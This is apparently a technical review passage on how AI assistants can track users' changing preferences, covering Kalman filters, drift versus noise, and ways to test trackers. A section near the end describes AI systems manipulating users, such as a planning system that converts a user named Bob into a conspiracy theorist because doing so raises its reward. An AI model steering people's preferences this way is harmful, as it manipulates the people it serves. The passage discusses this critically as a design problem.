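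For a user who alternates between two types, the assistant can put a prior on how fast the user switches. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, give a version that closely fits the running example. They use a grid in which each point i pairs a switch probability h_i with a stray-pick probability s_i and runs its own two-type hidden Markov model. After each pick, the algorithm multiplies each point's weight by the probability that its model gave to that pick. The overall belief is the weighted average of the models' beliefs. Fang and Piray wrote the algorithm to model how people learn, but an assistant could use it too.

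With s fixed at 20% and equal starting weights, ten concise picks in a row make h = 0.01 five times as probable as h = 0.2, and twenty make it about 35 times as probable. An assistant using this grid therefore adapts quickly at first, then more slowly if the user's picks stay consistent.

### Did the preference move, or was the edit a fluke?

After a surprising edit, the gain should rise if the preference has moved and fall if the edits have become noisier. Psychologists call these two sources of surprise *volatility* and *stochasticity*, and they correspond to Q and R.

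The *volatile Kalman filter*, which Piray and Daw introduced in their 2020 paper, treats surprise as evidence about drift. It runs the usual Kalman equations and also updates Q after each observation:

Q_t = Q_{t−1} + u · [(θ̂_t − θ̂_{t−1})² + P_{t−1} + P_t − 2(1 − K_t)P_{t−1} − Q_{t−1}]

Without its final Q_{t−1}, the bracket estimates the square of the preference's latest step. If that estimate is larger than the old Q, Q rises at a rate set by the constant u, which is between 0 and 1. With u = 0.1, an edit of 7 when the estimated preference is 3 raises Q from 0.01 to 0.025, and the gain for the next edit is 0.107 instead of 0.095. On data simulated from the filter's own assumptions, its error was only 2.7% above that of a near-exact method with 10,000 particles.

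The equation pushes Q too high for slow preferences. Even if every edit matches the prediction exactly, the bracket reduces to K_t(P_{t−1} − Q_{t−1}), which keeps raising Q until it equals P and the gain is 0.5. For the editing user, whose edits are noisy, the gain would eventually settle at about 0.7, although the best value is 0.095. The accuracy test started with Q equal to R, where the best gain is 0.62, so the bias did little harm there. Replacing the bracket with (Q/S)²(d² − S), which uses the exact expected squared step, removes the bias. The new bracket raises Q when the squared prediction error is larger than expected and lowers it when the error is smaller. But it changes Q much more slowly, and the same edit of 7 would raise Q by only about 1%, because one edit contains little information about a small Q. For yes-or-no picks, Piray and Daw's version doesn't have the same floor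 on the gain, and its step size settles near a constant that the designer can set low.

Correcting the equation still leaves R fixed. Suppose the editing user becomes careless and R doubles from 1 to 2 while Q stays at 0.01. The best gain falls from 0.095 to 0.068. But if the designer keeps R at 1 and fits Q by likelihood, the fitted Q is about 0.15 and the gain rises to 0.32. Fitting only R can cause the opposite error. If Q rises tenfold to 0.1 while R stays at 1, the best gain is 0.27, but fitting R with Q fixed at 0.01 lowers the gain to 0.085.

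Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, found the same reversals in simulations that crossed two levels of drift with two levels of noise. Their full model estimated both and adjusted its gain in the right direction each time. Without the part that estimates noise, it learned faster when the noise increased. Without the part that estimates drift, it learned more slowly when the drift increased. Holding either one fixed can therefore make the filter respond in the wrong direction, not just respond less.

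### Telling drift from noise

Drift and noise both make the evidence more variable, but drift raises the correlation between successive observations, while noise lowers it. This is because a real change in preference carries over to the next edit, whereas a fluke affects only one. Piray and Daw make this point about autocorrelation, calling drift "volatility" and noise "stochasticity".

For a random walk, the effect is simplest in the *changes* from one score to the next. A change contains one step of drift, the new edit's noise, and minus the previous edit's noise, so

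variance of a change = Q + 2R

covariance of two successive changes = −R

When a fluke moves the score, the next edit brings it back, so successive changes tend to have opposite signs. With Q = 0.01 and R = 1, the changes have a variance of 2.01, and the correlation between one change and the next is −0.50. For a user with Q = 1 and R = 0.505, the variance is the same but the correlation is only −0.25.

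Solving the two formulas for Q and R is a poor way to measure slow drift. After 100 edits, the estimate of Q is typically off by about 0.28, which is 28 times the true value in the running example. Estimating from the likelihood is much more accurate because it uses correlations at every distance, not just between neighbours. Tandeo and colleagues describe methods of both kinds from weather forecasting and note that a single prediction error isn't enough to separate Q from R.

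The variance of the picks doesn't help, because every pick has the same size. As with the hidden Markov model, we need to measure how quickly the correlation between picks fades with distance, so neighbouring picks alone are not enough. For example, neighbouring picks have a correlation of 0.32 both for a user who makes 20% stray picks and switches preference with probability h = 0.05, and for a user who never strays but switches with probability 0.34. Picks two steps apart distinguish these users, with a correlation of 0.29 for the first and 0.10 for the second.

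Piray and Daw's 2021 model estimates both sources live with a particle filter. Each particle is a guess at the current Q and R and has its own Kalman filter. About 100 particles were enough. Piray and Daw first tried an approximation that needs less computation and simplifies the dependence between the two guesses, but it did poorly at dividing the surprise between drift and noise. An assistant should likewise keep a joint belief over drift and noise, as Fang and Piray's grid does, because evidence for one is usually evidence against the other.

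Akhlaghi and colleagues use a simpler rule that needs no particles. After each observation, their filter sets Q to 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times the square of the estimate's latest change, and adjusts R using the remaining error. In the vehicle example, this cut the squared error from 3.54 to 0.12 when Q was initially 100 times too small, but raised it from 0.051 to 0.072 when the original settings were already right. The rule is therefore worth using when the designer has little idea of the true values, but not when the model is already well fitted.

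Experiments on people give some idea of how hard it is to separate drift from noise with short records. In Piray and Daw (2024), *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, 223 people tried to catch bags dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movement was the drift, and the wind added the noise. The average participant correctly learned more slowly when the noise increased and faster when the drift increased, but almost 30% did the opposite for noise and 35% did the opposite for drift.

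In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) gave 70 people a choice task in blocks of 60 trials. The participants responded properly to drift but not to noise. A Bayesian model that saw the same outcomes responded properly to both, so the outcomes held enough information to do so. Pulcu and Browning then made the model's grid of possible drift and noise levels coarser, at the extreme leaving only "high" and "low" for each. The coarser model failed in much the same way as the participants, by mistaking noise for drift. A filter limited to two drift levels and two noise levels to save computation may make the same mistake.

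### When the best settings are not the true variances

The true variances of the drift and the noise are the right values for Q and R, respectively, only if the rest of the model is also correct. Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay (2021), in *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter*, studied filters for which the designer has a training set with the true states. Instead of measuring the two noise covariances from that set, as is usual, they adjusted Q and R by gradient descent to minimize the tracking error.

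The main case is a radar that tracks simulated aircraft, with 1,500 for training and 1,000 for testing in each scenario. The radar's noise is independent from one moment to the next when measured as distance and angle, but not once converted to ordinary coordinates, because most of it lies along the line from the radar to the aircraft, and that line turns slowly. This dependence is easy to overlook. Across dozens of experiments with radar, video and laser data, the directly optimised filters had consistently lower errors and beat even filters that used the exact noise covariances. A neural network that had seemed better than the Kalman filter on the radar problem lost its advantage once the filter was optimised in the same way, so it is worth tuning a filter before replacing it with a network.

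A similar problem can arise when an assistant's user makes stray edits in bursts. Suppose the noise in each edit has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in the one before, as it might during a hurried afternoon, while the true variances are still Q = 0.01 and R = 1. The Kalman formula gives the usual gain of 0.095, and the error variance is now 0.36. The best fixed gain, about 0.04, lowers it to 0.27. To get that gain from the formula, the designer would have to set R to about 7 instead of its true value of 1.

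Greenberg and colleagues' method needs the true states, but a designer can't observe a user's true preference. Tuning the filter to predict the next edit avoids this problem but works badly in this example, because the user's hurry carries over to the next edit and a filter that follows the hurry predicts that edit better. Choosing the speed by one-step likelihood would give a gain of about 0.9 and an error variance of 0.96, more than three times that of the best gain. If the designer instead scores predictions of the edit ten steps later, when most of the hurry has passed, the best-scoring gain is about 0.045. The assistant could also occasionally ask the user what level of detail they generally want, and the designer could tune the filter to match the answers.

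## What a wrong drift assumption does to the help a person gets

An assistant acts on its belief, so a wrong drift prior affects the answers a person gets and the questions they have to deal with. Suppose the assistant in the running example can either answer in one style or ask, which means showing both versions and letting the user choose. An answer in the wrong style has a loss of 1, and asking has a loss of 0.1 for the extra effort. The assistant sees the user's pick either way, because a user who gets one version can switch to the other with a click.

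Asking brings no extra evidence here, so the assistant only has to compare the expected losses for the current question. The expected loss from answering equals the chance of choosing the wrong style, so the assistant should ask whenever that chance exceeds 0.1. It calculates this chance from the predicted belief, because the user's preference may have changed since the last pick.

Suppose a user who has picked the concise answer many times in a row changes their mind and now picks the detailed answer every time. The percentages are the assistant's predicted probability, before each question, that the user prefers concise answers.

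| Question after the change | h = 0.001 | h = 0.05 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9%, wrong answer | 93.5%, wrong answer | 75.5%, asks |
| 2 | 99.4%, wrong answer | 75.3%, asks | 46.1%, asks |
| 3 | 97.4%, wrong answer | 43.9%, asks | 30.6%, asks |
| 4 | 90.4%, wrong answer | 19.7%, asks | 26.0%, asks |
| 5 | 70.1%, asks | 10.2%, asks | 24.8%, asks |
| 6 | 37.0%, asks | 7.5%, right answer | 24.6%, asks |
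| 7 | 12.9%, asks | 6.8%, right answer | 24.5%, asks |
| 8 | 3.7%, right answer | 6.6%, right answer | 24.5%, asks |
| Total cost | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

At h = 0.2 the assistant never makes a mistake, but it also never stops asking. However consistent the user is, the predicted belief in either style can't rise above 75.5%, so a guess would always have at least a 24.5% chance of being wrong. The assistant also never stops asking at any other switch probability above about 0.077. By contrast, after 20 concise picks, a static filter would give 19 wrong answers before asking its first question.

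The ranking reverses when the user's preferences don't change. Over 100 questions from a stable user whose picks are 80% reliable, the assistant asks about once at h = 0.001, 40 times at h = 0.05 and 100 times at h = 0.2. It asks 40 times at h = 0.05 because each stray pick makes it ask twice. If we ignore stray picks just after a change, h = 0.05 does better overall than h = 0.001 only when the user changes their mind more often than about once every 75 questions.

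People seem to want an assistant that asks only when it has reason to. Dey, Das and colleagues showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which reply they preferred (*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). When the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, 90% of choices went to a reply that acted on it and 4% to one that asked or checked. When the evidence had become ambiguous, 9% went to a reply that acted on the old preference and 55% to one that asked or checked. Most of the rest went to replies that offered options without committing to one.

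A drift prior can be wrong about how fast preferences move, how they move, or what caused the change in behaviour. Each mistake has its own symptoms:

| Mistake in the drift prior | What the person notices |
|---|---|
| Too slow | Corrections have no effect, and the assistant is confidently wrong |
| Too fast | The style swings after a stray pick, or the questions never end |
| Wrong shape | After a sudden change, answers creep through versions the person never wanted |
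| Wrong source | The assistant "learns" a new preference from a tired evening, a new topic or an experiment |

### Too slow: corrections that have no effect

When an assistant assumes too little drift, the person has to make the same correction again and again. The assistant rarely asks for help, because a slow filter also underestimates its error, as the comparison of assumed and true process noise showed.

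Language models that read a user's history without an explicit filter can fail in the same way. Dey and colleagues tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, on 25,006 conversational turns with simulated users. The models' main strategy was to act on the old preference in 59% of replies when that preference had become uncertain, and in 52% when the user had revised it. The models picked a suitable reply from four candidates more than 80% of the time, and when told which strategy to use, they followed it on 95% of turns. They could recognise and carry out the right strategy but often didn't choose it unprompted. None of five prompting methods helped consistently. Training the models on people's choices of strategy worked better.

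*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) made the change harder to spot. Its simulated users mention a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, but don't say how it changed their preferences. The model must then choose among five replies, one of which fits the old preference. All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors were evenly spread, but the excess was small, at 29% of wrong answers compared with an expected 25%. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the errors had other causes.

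A follow-up on 200 questions about changed preferences provides stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, which suggests that the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. An assistant that can't infer the effect of a new job may therefore gain much more from asking the user a short question than from searching old conversations more effectively.

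An assistant can also slow its own learning by showing only what it already predicts the person wants. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews according to each user's interests. When a simulated user's main interest moved gradually from one product aspect to another, two versions of the system both lagged. The version that chose evidence partly at random recovered better than the other, which had become locked into its early selections. The user sees slow adaptation whether the filter's gain is too low or it receives too little new evidence, but raising the process noise fixes only the first problem.

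### Too fast: swings and endless questions

When an assistant assumes too much drift, it mistakes ordinary inconsistency for a change in preferences. At h = 0.2, a single misclick changes the next answer, or leads to more questions if the assistant can ask them. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy found a similar drawback to exploration with PEARL while ratings were still changing.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a burst of interest is misleading. Of 1,554 sustained histories, each following one user's engagement with one category of content, 77% showed repeated engagement, 13% faded and 1% were short bursts. These proportions cover only sustained histories, so they probably understate how often a single click is misleading. The paper recommends treating bursts as passing episodes unless later evidence supports them. When models tested on the benchmark failed, they often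 made the opposite mistake of reviving expired interests, such as planning a cruise or practising Spanish.

One remedy is to limit how far any single update can go. *PaperFlow* (2026), a system that recommends research papers, caps the change in each topic's weight:

|T_{t+1}(z) − T_t(z)| ≤ ε

If T_t(z), the weight of topic z at round t, can change by at most ε per round, a stray click has little effect on the profile, but the profile also responds slowly to a real change. If a researcher's weight on a topic should rise by 0.6 and ε is 0.05, the profile needs at least 12 rounds to catch up, however clear the evidence is. The cap therefore assumes that preferences drift gradually.

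### Wrong in shape: a jump tracked as a crawl

When the editing user's preference jumps from level 3 to level 7, the Kalman filter with a gain of 0.095 makes the first 14 answers more than one level too brief. Answers at levels 4 and 5 suit neither the old preference nor the new one. An assistant that asks only when the filter's variance is high will not ask during this period, because the errors don't raise the variance.

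The data behind *HorizonBench* suggest that people's preferences sometimes change this quickly. Li and colleagues had 160 people rate preferences that a planned experience might affect, once before it and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences, between two and five of the six related ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those changes may be rating noise, but a filter whose prior allows only small steps would be slow to follow the real ones.

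When a preference changes gradually but the filter assumes sudden jumps and uses hard resets, the filter barely moves its estimate while the evidence builds up, then discards everything. The user gets stale answers for a long time, followed by an abrupt change of style.

A filter can also be wrong about the direction of drift. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a recommender that predicts a user's tastes will keep moving the same way. The paper suggests that this may help users with a clear trend and hurt those whose tastes go back and forth, which could explain its weaker results for users with a medium amount of drift. That explanation is untested, but the mechanism is plausible. If someone asks for longer answers for three weeks because of an exam, a filter that extends the trend will make them even longer just as the exam ends.

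### Wrong in source: when behaviour changes but values do not

Even when the drift prior has the right speed and shape, the filter can treat a change in how a person picks as a change in what they value. Picks also depend on attention, mood, topic and experience. If a tired user still prefers concise answers but picks them only 60% of the time instead of 80%, the chance that two picks in a row go against the preference rises from 4% to 16%. At h = 0.05, each such pair can reverse the filter's belief, so the assistant may record several changes of mind in one evening.

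*Time-evolving psychological processes over repeated decisions* (2019) models how practice and tiredness change the way people make simple decisions over a session. Time-varying models fitted the data much better than a static one. Some of the static model's estimates also differed systematically from the time-varying ones, so a model that ignores fatigue doesn't simply estimate a person's average behaviour.

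It is hard to tell from choices alone whether a person has changed their mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis each completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, and six of the comparisons came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the comparison was difficult. Models trained on each person's choices had error rates about 16 points higher for the people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable.

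Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They might have been tired and saving effort, in which case an assistant should keep using their earlier judgements, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later judgements a better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a person's choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and that researchers should also collect people's reasons. A better filter can't solve this problem, because both explanations can predict the same choices.

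There is also no agreed line between a changed preference and a passing state. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, but few people would call that a change in values. Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly, as everything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. They think that hunger and changes of belief should generally not count as changes in reward, but point out that current methods for learning rewards often can't tell the difference. A designer can include the hour, the topic or the length of the session in the visible state, but the effects of anything left out will look like drift.

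### People who are still learning what they like

The best-studied mistake about the source of a change in behaviour concerns people who are still finding out what they want. A new user may try detailed answers for a week without preferring them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a set of options whose average rewards are fixed but unknown to the person. In each round the person asks for an option, the robot decides which one to provide, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees only the requests. The person's behaviour changes as they learn, even though the average rewards stay the same.

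Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner, each choosing among four options over 50 rounds. They trained one robot for each kind, and another that assumed the person already knew the best option and made occasional mistakes. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot with the right model of learning | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
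|---|---|---|
| Usually requests the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a reward, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Requests each option according to the chance that it is best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well (upper-credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

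Ignoring learning made help worse than no help for four of the five learners. One cause is overconfidence. For three of the learners, the robot's belief under the wrong model described the true rewards worse after only five requests than its starting belief did. A second cause is that the mistake can sustain itself. If a person has bad luck the first time they try a good option, they stop asking for it, and a robot that always provides the most requested option then never lets them try it again.

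Modelling the person as a learner is not enough if the model is badly wrong. The robot trained for near-optimal learners reduced the reward of four of the five types of learner, including the near-optimal ones. In a variant where the robot chose between acting and watching, the robot that modelled learning first showed the person the options, then watched which ones they requested before settling on one. An assistant could likewise vary its answers to a new user for a while before treating that user's choices as evidence of a stable taste.

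*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found a similar effect when the observer only watches. A simulated person learned their way around a small grid, and the observer had to identify their reward function from 25 possibilities, a 4% chance by guessing. After 181 attempts, an observer who assumed that the person wasn't learning gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. When the person had a middling value of one learning parameter, the probability of the true reward was at least 20% for most values the observer might assume for that parameter. Treating an experienced person as a learner was also harmful, so the designer can't assume learning in every case.

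Both experiments used simulated people with simple learning rules, so the effects won't be the same size in real users. The error will probably still be in the same direction, because a person's first choices in an unfamiliar setting reflect what they know at least as much as what they value. Giles and Chan found that inference was worst on the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people get used to a system before recording their choices.

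### When the assistant causes the change

If people's goals change with experience, a robot that models this can also steer the change. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, compared robots that modeled human learning with robots that did not. The robot arm executed the average of its own commands and a simulated person's. In one task, the person was taking an object to a tray without noticing that only one of three trays had enough room. In another, the person reached for a cup in a straight line, although a grasp from above was more likely to succeed. The researchers assumed the robot could identify the better goal.

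The robot whose model left out human learning applied too little effort to change the person's goal. The robot and the person worked against each other for a while, and then the robot stopped resisting and carried out the person's commands. The other robot had learned from 50 demonstrations how the person's goal changed in response to what they saw. It applied more effort at first, the person adopted its goal, and afterwards it needed to help less. Its task cost was lower in both tasks.

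The study with real people tested a narrower question, whether a robot can help people learn its physics. Twelve participants provided data on how people learn to steer a robot arm that pulls to one side, and ten others took part in the test. Each of these ten steered one version of the arm while the robot taught them, by exaggerating the pull at first, and another version with no teaching. Their commands were significantly closer to the best ones with teaching (F(1,19) = 12.9, p = 0.001), although they noticed no improvement in their own performance or understanding. This is evidence that people learn a robot's physics faster when it teaches them than when they learn alone. The study didn't compare the two kinds of assistance or involve anyone's preferences, so the evidence for the advantage of modelling changing goals comes only from the simulations.

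Nobody instructed the simulated robot to change the person's goal. It did so because this was the cheapest way to complete the task, and it did good only because the robot really knew best. Carroll and colleagues study what happens without that guarantee, using a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP). It has a set of visible states, a set of reward parameters, a set of assistant actions and a reward function R_θ for each θ. Its transition rule covers both the state and the preference:

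T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The filters described earlier use p(θ_t | θ_{t−1}), which leaves out the action a. When the action matters, a filter fitted to past records learns an average over whatever the assistant happened to do:

p̄(θ′ | θ) = Σ_a π(a | θ) · p(θ′ | θ, a)

Here π(a | θ) is how often the assistant took action a while the user had preference θ. Suppose a user who prefers detailed answers has a 2% chance of switching to prefer concise ones each time the assistant leads with a concise answer, and a 0.2% chance otherwise. If the assistant leads with concise answers 90% of the time, the fitted switch probability is about 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 1.8%. The filter will track this user's preference and predict their picks accurately, but it will record the change as ordinary drift even though the assistant caused most of it. To detect the assistant's influence, the designer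 needs records in which the assistant sometimes led with the other style for reasons unrelated to the user, for instance at random.

The danger grows when an assistant plans ahead. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want them. The first exposure scores −100 by his current preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment does best by converting him. We assumed the same objective for the assistant in the running example. Perfect tracking doesn't reduce the problem, because the system's estimate of what Bob wants is already correct at every step.

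### Which preference should count

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. A good filter can detect that her preference has changed, but it can't determine which request the assistant should honour. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic model of how people prepare for decisions, suggests looking at the cause of the change. The earlier preference seems the better standard if the person gave in to temptation, and the later one if their circumstances changed, such as through illness or parenthood. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing the cause, which people's choices often don't reveal.

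Always optimising a person's first preference doesn't solve the problem. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his reward, optimising that reward would keep him one. Optimising the first preference can also make someone miserable by their own later standards. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant helps him become one, but he hates the life. Optimising the final preference is riskier still, because it allows a system to do anything to a person as long as they end up approving of it.

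Another response is to limit how far ahead the system plans. A short planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and removes the incentive for influence whose reward comes late, as in Bob's case. But it also makes the system ignore delayed harms. Clickbait attracts attention now and reduces a user's trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it every time, while one with a longer horizon may not. No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence, and a shorter one also makes the assistant less useful for tasks that need planning.

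Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective requires the system's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. They leave open the possibility that the task can be done, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

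*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise that limits how far the system may move a person's expected preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. One limit applies to each step and another to the total. This would stop rapid conversions like Bob's, but choosing the limits and the baseline is still a value judgement. The proposal also requires an estimate of how the person would have changed without the system, which a filter that treats all drift as external can't provide.

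## Testing whether a tracker follows the person

A tracker can predict most of a person's choices and still miss every change of mind, so its designer needs to test specifically whether it follows those changes. Simulated users are a sensible place to start, because the designer knows the true preference at every step only in a simulation. Recorded interactions come next, since they contain real behaviour but not the preferences behind it. The last stage is monitoring the tracker's prediction errors while people use the assistant.

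### Simulated users with known drift

A simulated user is a program that holds a preference, changes it on a schedule, and produces picks or edits with a known amount of noise. A designer should simulate at least these five:

- a user who never changes;
- a user who drifts gradually, in small random steps;
- a user who changes abruptly;
- a user who changes in only one respect, for instance wanting more explanation but no more examples;
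- a user who breaks the filter's assumptions, perhaps by moving steadily in one direction, or by picking carelessly for an afternoon without a change of mind.

For each user, the designer measures the lag, the error when nothing changes, and the calibration (whether a 95% range contains the true preference 95% of the time). The remaining measure is regret against an assistant that knows the current preference:

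Regret = Σ_t [R(s_t, a*_t; θ_t) − R(s_t, a_t; θ_t)]

Here a*_t is the action the fully informed assistant would choose. In the running example, this counts the questions on which the assistant leads with the wrong style.

The table shows some of these measures for the user who edits answers to the right level of detail, with edit noise R = 1. The slow filter assumes Q = 0.01 and has a gain of 0.095. The fast one assumes Q = 1 and has a gain of 0.62. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

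| Simulated user | Typical error, slow filter | Typical error, fast filter | How often the slow filter's 95% range contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0.22 | 0.67 | 99% |
| Random steps with variance 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 95% |
| Jumps from level 3 to level 7 (first 20 edits) | 1.9 | 0.76 | 11% |
| Rises steadily by 0.05 levels per edit | 0.53 | 0.67 | 72% |

After the jump, the slow filter takes 23 edits to close 90% of the gap and the fast one takes three. Added up across answers, the shortfall in detail is 4/K levels, or 42 for the slow filter and 6.5 for the fast one. A designer who tested only the second user would find the slow filter perfectly calibrated.

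For the user who changes in one respect, the designer should also measure the error in the preferences that stayed the same. Suppose the user starts to want four more units of explanation, but the assistant measures only the total length. A Kalman filter with equal uncertainty about explanation and examples will raise its estimate of each by two units. Its predictions of length will soon be right again, but its estimate for examples, which was right before, will be two units too high.

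A single average can hide slow adaptation. Over 1,000 questions, an assistant that makes 100 scattered mistakes and one that makes 100 in a row after the person changes their mind both score 90%. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt by using recent experience as input, without retraining. It recommends reporting the whole performance curve: the level before a change, the drop just after it, the recovery time, and how quickly the agent readapts when an old situation returns. It also suggests deliberately adding outdated evidence to an agent's history and measuring how far its performance falls.

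### Replaying recorded interactions

In a replay, the tracker goes through a real user's record in order and predicts each choice before seeing it. The score is the average log loss, as in the sports comparisons. In the running example, an assistant that always knew the current preference would score 0.500, and one that always gave both options a 50% chance would score 0.693. A difference of 0.02 between two filters is therefore about a tenth of the gap between those scores.

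The designer should use one group of users to set how quickly the filter adapts and another group to test it. Averaging within each user first, then across users, keeps a few heavy users from dominating the result. The test should compare the filter with a static filter and with a rule that always predicts the user's last pick.

If a tracker beats the static filter, the designer can shuffle the order of each user's picks and run both again. Shuffling removes any evidence of change but keeps the totals, so an advantage that came from tracking should disappear. Changes of topic or mood also affect the order of picks, so this test can't prove that preferences changed.

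A replay can't measure lag or regret, because nobody recorded the true preference. It also covers only the answers that an earlier system showed.

### What the prediction errors reveal

Some checks need no knowledge of the true preference, so they work both on records and in live use. For each edit, the prediction error is d_t = y_t − θ̂⁻_t, and the filter expects it to have variance S_t = P⁻_t + R. Dividing by the expected size gives a standardised error, z_t = d_t/√S_t. If the filter's model is right, n of these errors should meet three conditions, within the margins shown:

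- the mean is near zero: (1/n) Σ z_t ≈ 0, within 2/√n;
- neighbouring errors are uncorrelated: Σ z_t z_{t−1} / Σ z_t² ≈ 0, within 2/√n;
- the squared errors match the predicted variance: (1/n) Σ z_t² ≈ 1, within 2√(2/n).

With 100 edits, the margins are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.28. For picks, d_t is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability p_t, and S_t is p_t(1 − p_t). The third condition is then easier to check by grouping the predictions and seeing whether, for instance, picks predicted at 80% happen about 80% of the time.

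A mean error far from zero suggests a trend that the drift prior leaves out. If the editing user's preferred level rises by 0.05 per edit and the gain is 0.095, the errors will average 0.05/0.095, or about half a level.

The correlation shows whether the gain is too low or too high. Let G be the variance of the gap between the preference and the estimate just before an edit. For a preference that follows a random walk, the covariance of successive errors is

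Cov(d_t, d_{t+1}) = (1 − K) · G − K · R

The first term comes from the part of the gap that the filter hasn't closed, which gives the next error the same sign. After the jump from level 3 to level 7, the slow filter's errors average 4.0, 3.6, 3.3 and 3.0. The second term comes from noise that the filter adds to the estimate. If one edit is 1 too high by chance and the gain is 0.62, the next error will average −0.62. The two terms cancel when K = G/(G + R), which is the best gain. So a positive correlation suggests that the filter is too slow, and a negative one suggests that it is too fast.

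The next table gives the long-run values when the true variances are Q = 0.01 and R = 1 and the filter assumes a different Q.

| Assumed Q | Correlation between successive errors | Average squared standardised error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +0.33 | 1.50 |
| 0.001 | +0.12 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 (correct) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.86 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.33 exceeds the margin after about 40 edits, but one of 0.12 takes about 280. The designer can therefore detect a very wrong speed fairly soon from one user's record, but may need to pool many users to detect a tenfold mistake in Q.

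If the correlation is near zero but the squared errors average 4, the ratio of Q to R is about right, but both are a quarter of what they should be. The filter's ranges are therefore half as wide as they should be.

El Kolei and Patras (2018), in *Analysis, Detection and Correction of Misspecified Discrete Time State Space Models*, use the same effect to correct a filter. They show that wrong parameters make the filter's errors correlated, then search for the parameters that minimise the correlation. They tested this on a simple simulated model whose true parameters were 0.9 and 3, starting the filter at 0.8 and 2.8. The method's estimates from 500 observations averaged 0.907 and 2.97 over 100 runs.

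These checks can mislead. Bursts of stray edits, like those of the hurried user described earlier, also make successive errors positively correlated, but making the filter faster would be the wrong response. The checks also test predictions of behaviour, so they can miss errors in the estimated preference. Suppose the user finds cutting text tiresome and always leaves answers one level more detailed than they would like. The estimate will settle one level too high, and the errors will still average zero. The system could discover the mistake only by occasionally asking the user directly.

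In live use, the designer can calculate the three values over each user's last 100 predictions. Each margin allows about one false alarm in 20, so with 1,000 users, each check would flag about 50 even if the filter were perfect. To avoid acting on chance results, the designer can use a stricter margin for individuals and also check the pooled errors of all users.

### How researchers have tested tracking

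Four systems illustrate how researchers test adaptation to changing preferences. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) presents BLR-HAC, a method for a household robot that puts objects where a person wants them. The second system is *PREFER*, the review summariser given earlier as an example of slow adaptation. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) trains simulated machines to balance several objectives within a budget. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a language model to a user's writing by generating a small set of extra weights from each new batch of text.

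| Test | Who or what supplied the preferences | How they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues | A program with random weights for each pairing of object and location | Replaced at random after episode 10 of 20 |
| *PREFER* | A program with hidden weights on ten aspects of a product | The main interest moved in a straight line from one aspect to another |
| Bui and Huynh | Random weights on up to nine objectives, plus a random cost limit | Moved towards new random values every 50 steps |
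| Xie and colleagues, reviews and abstracts | Real authors, through what they wrote | Unknown; the texts were in date order |
| Xie and colleagues, films | Invented users who like or dislike four genres | Some genres reversed between two batches of ratings |

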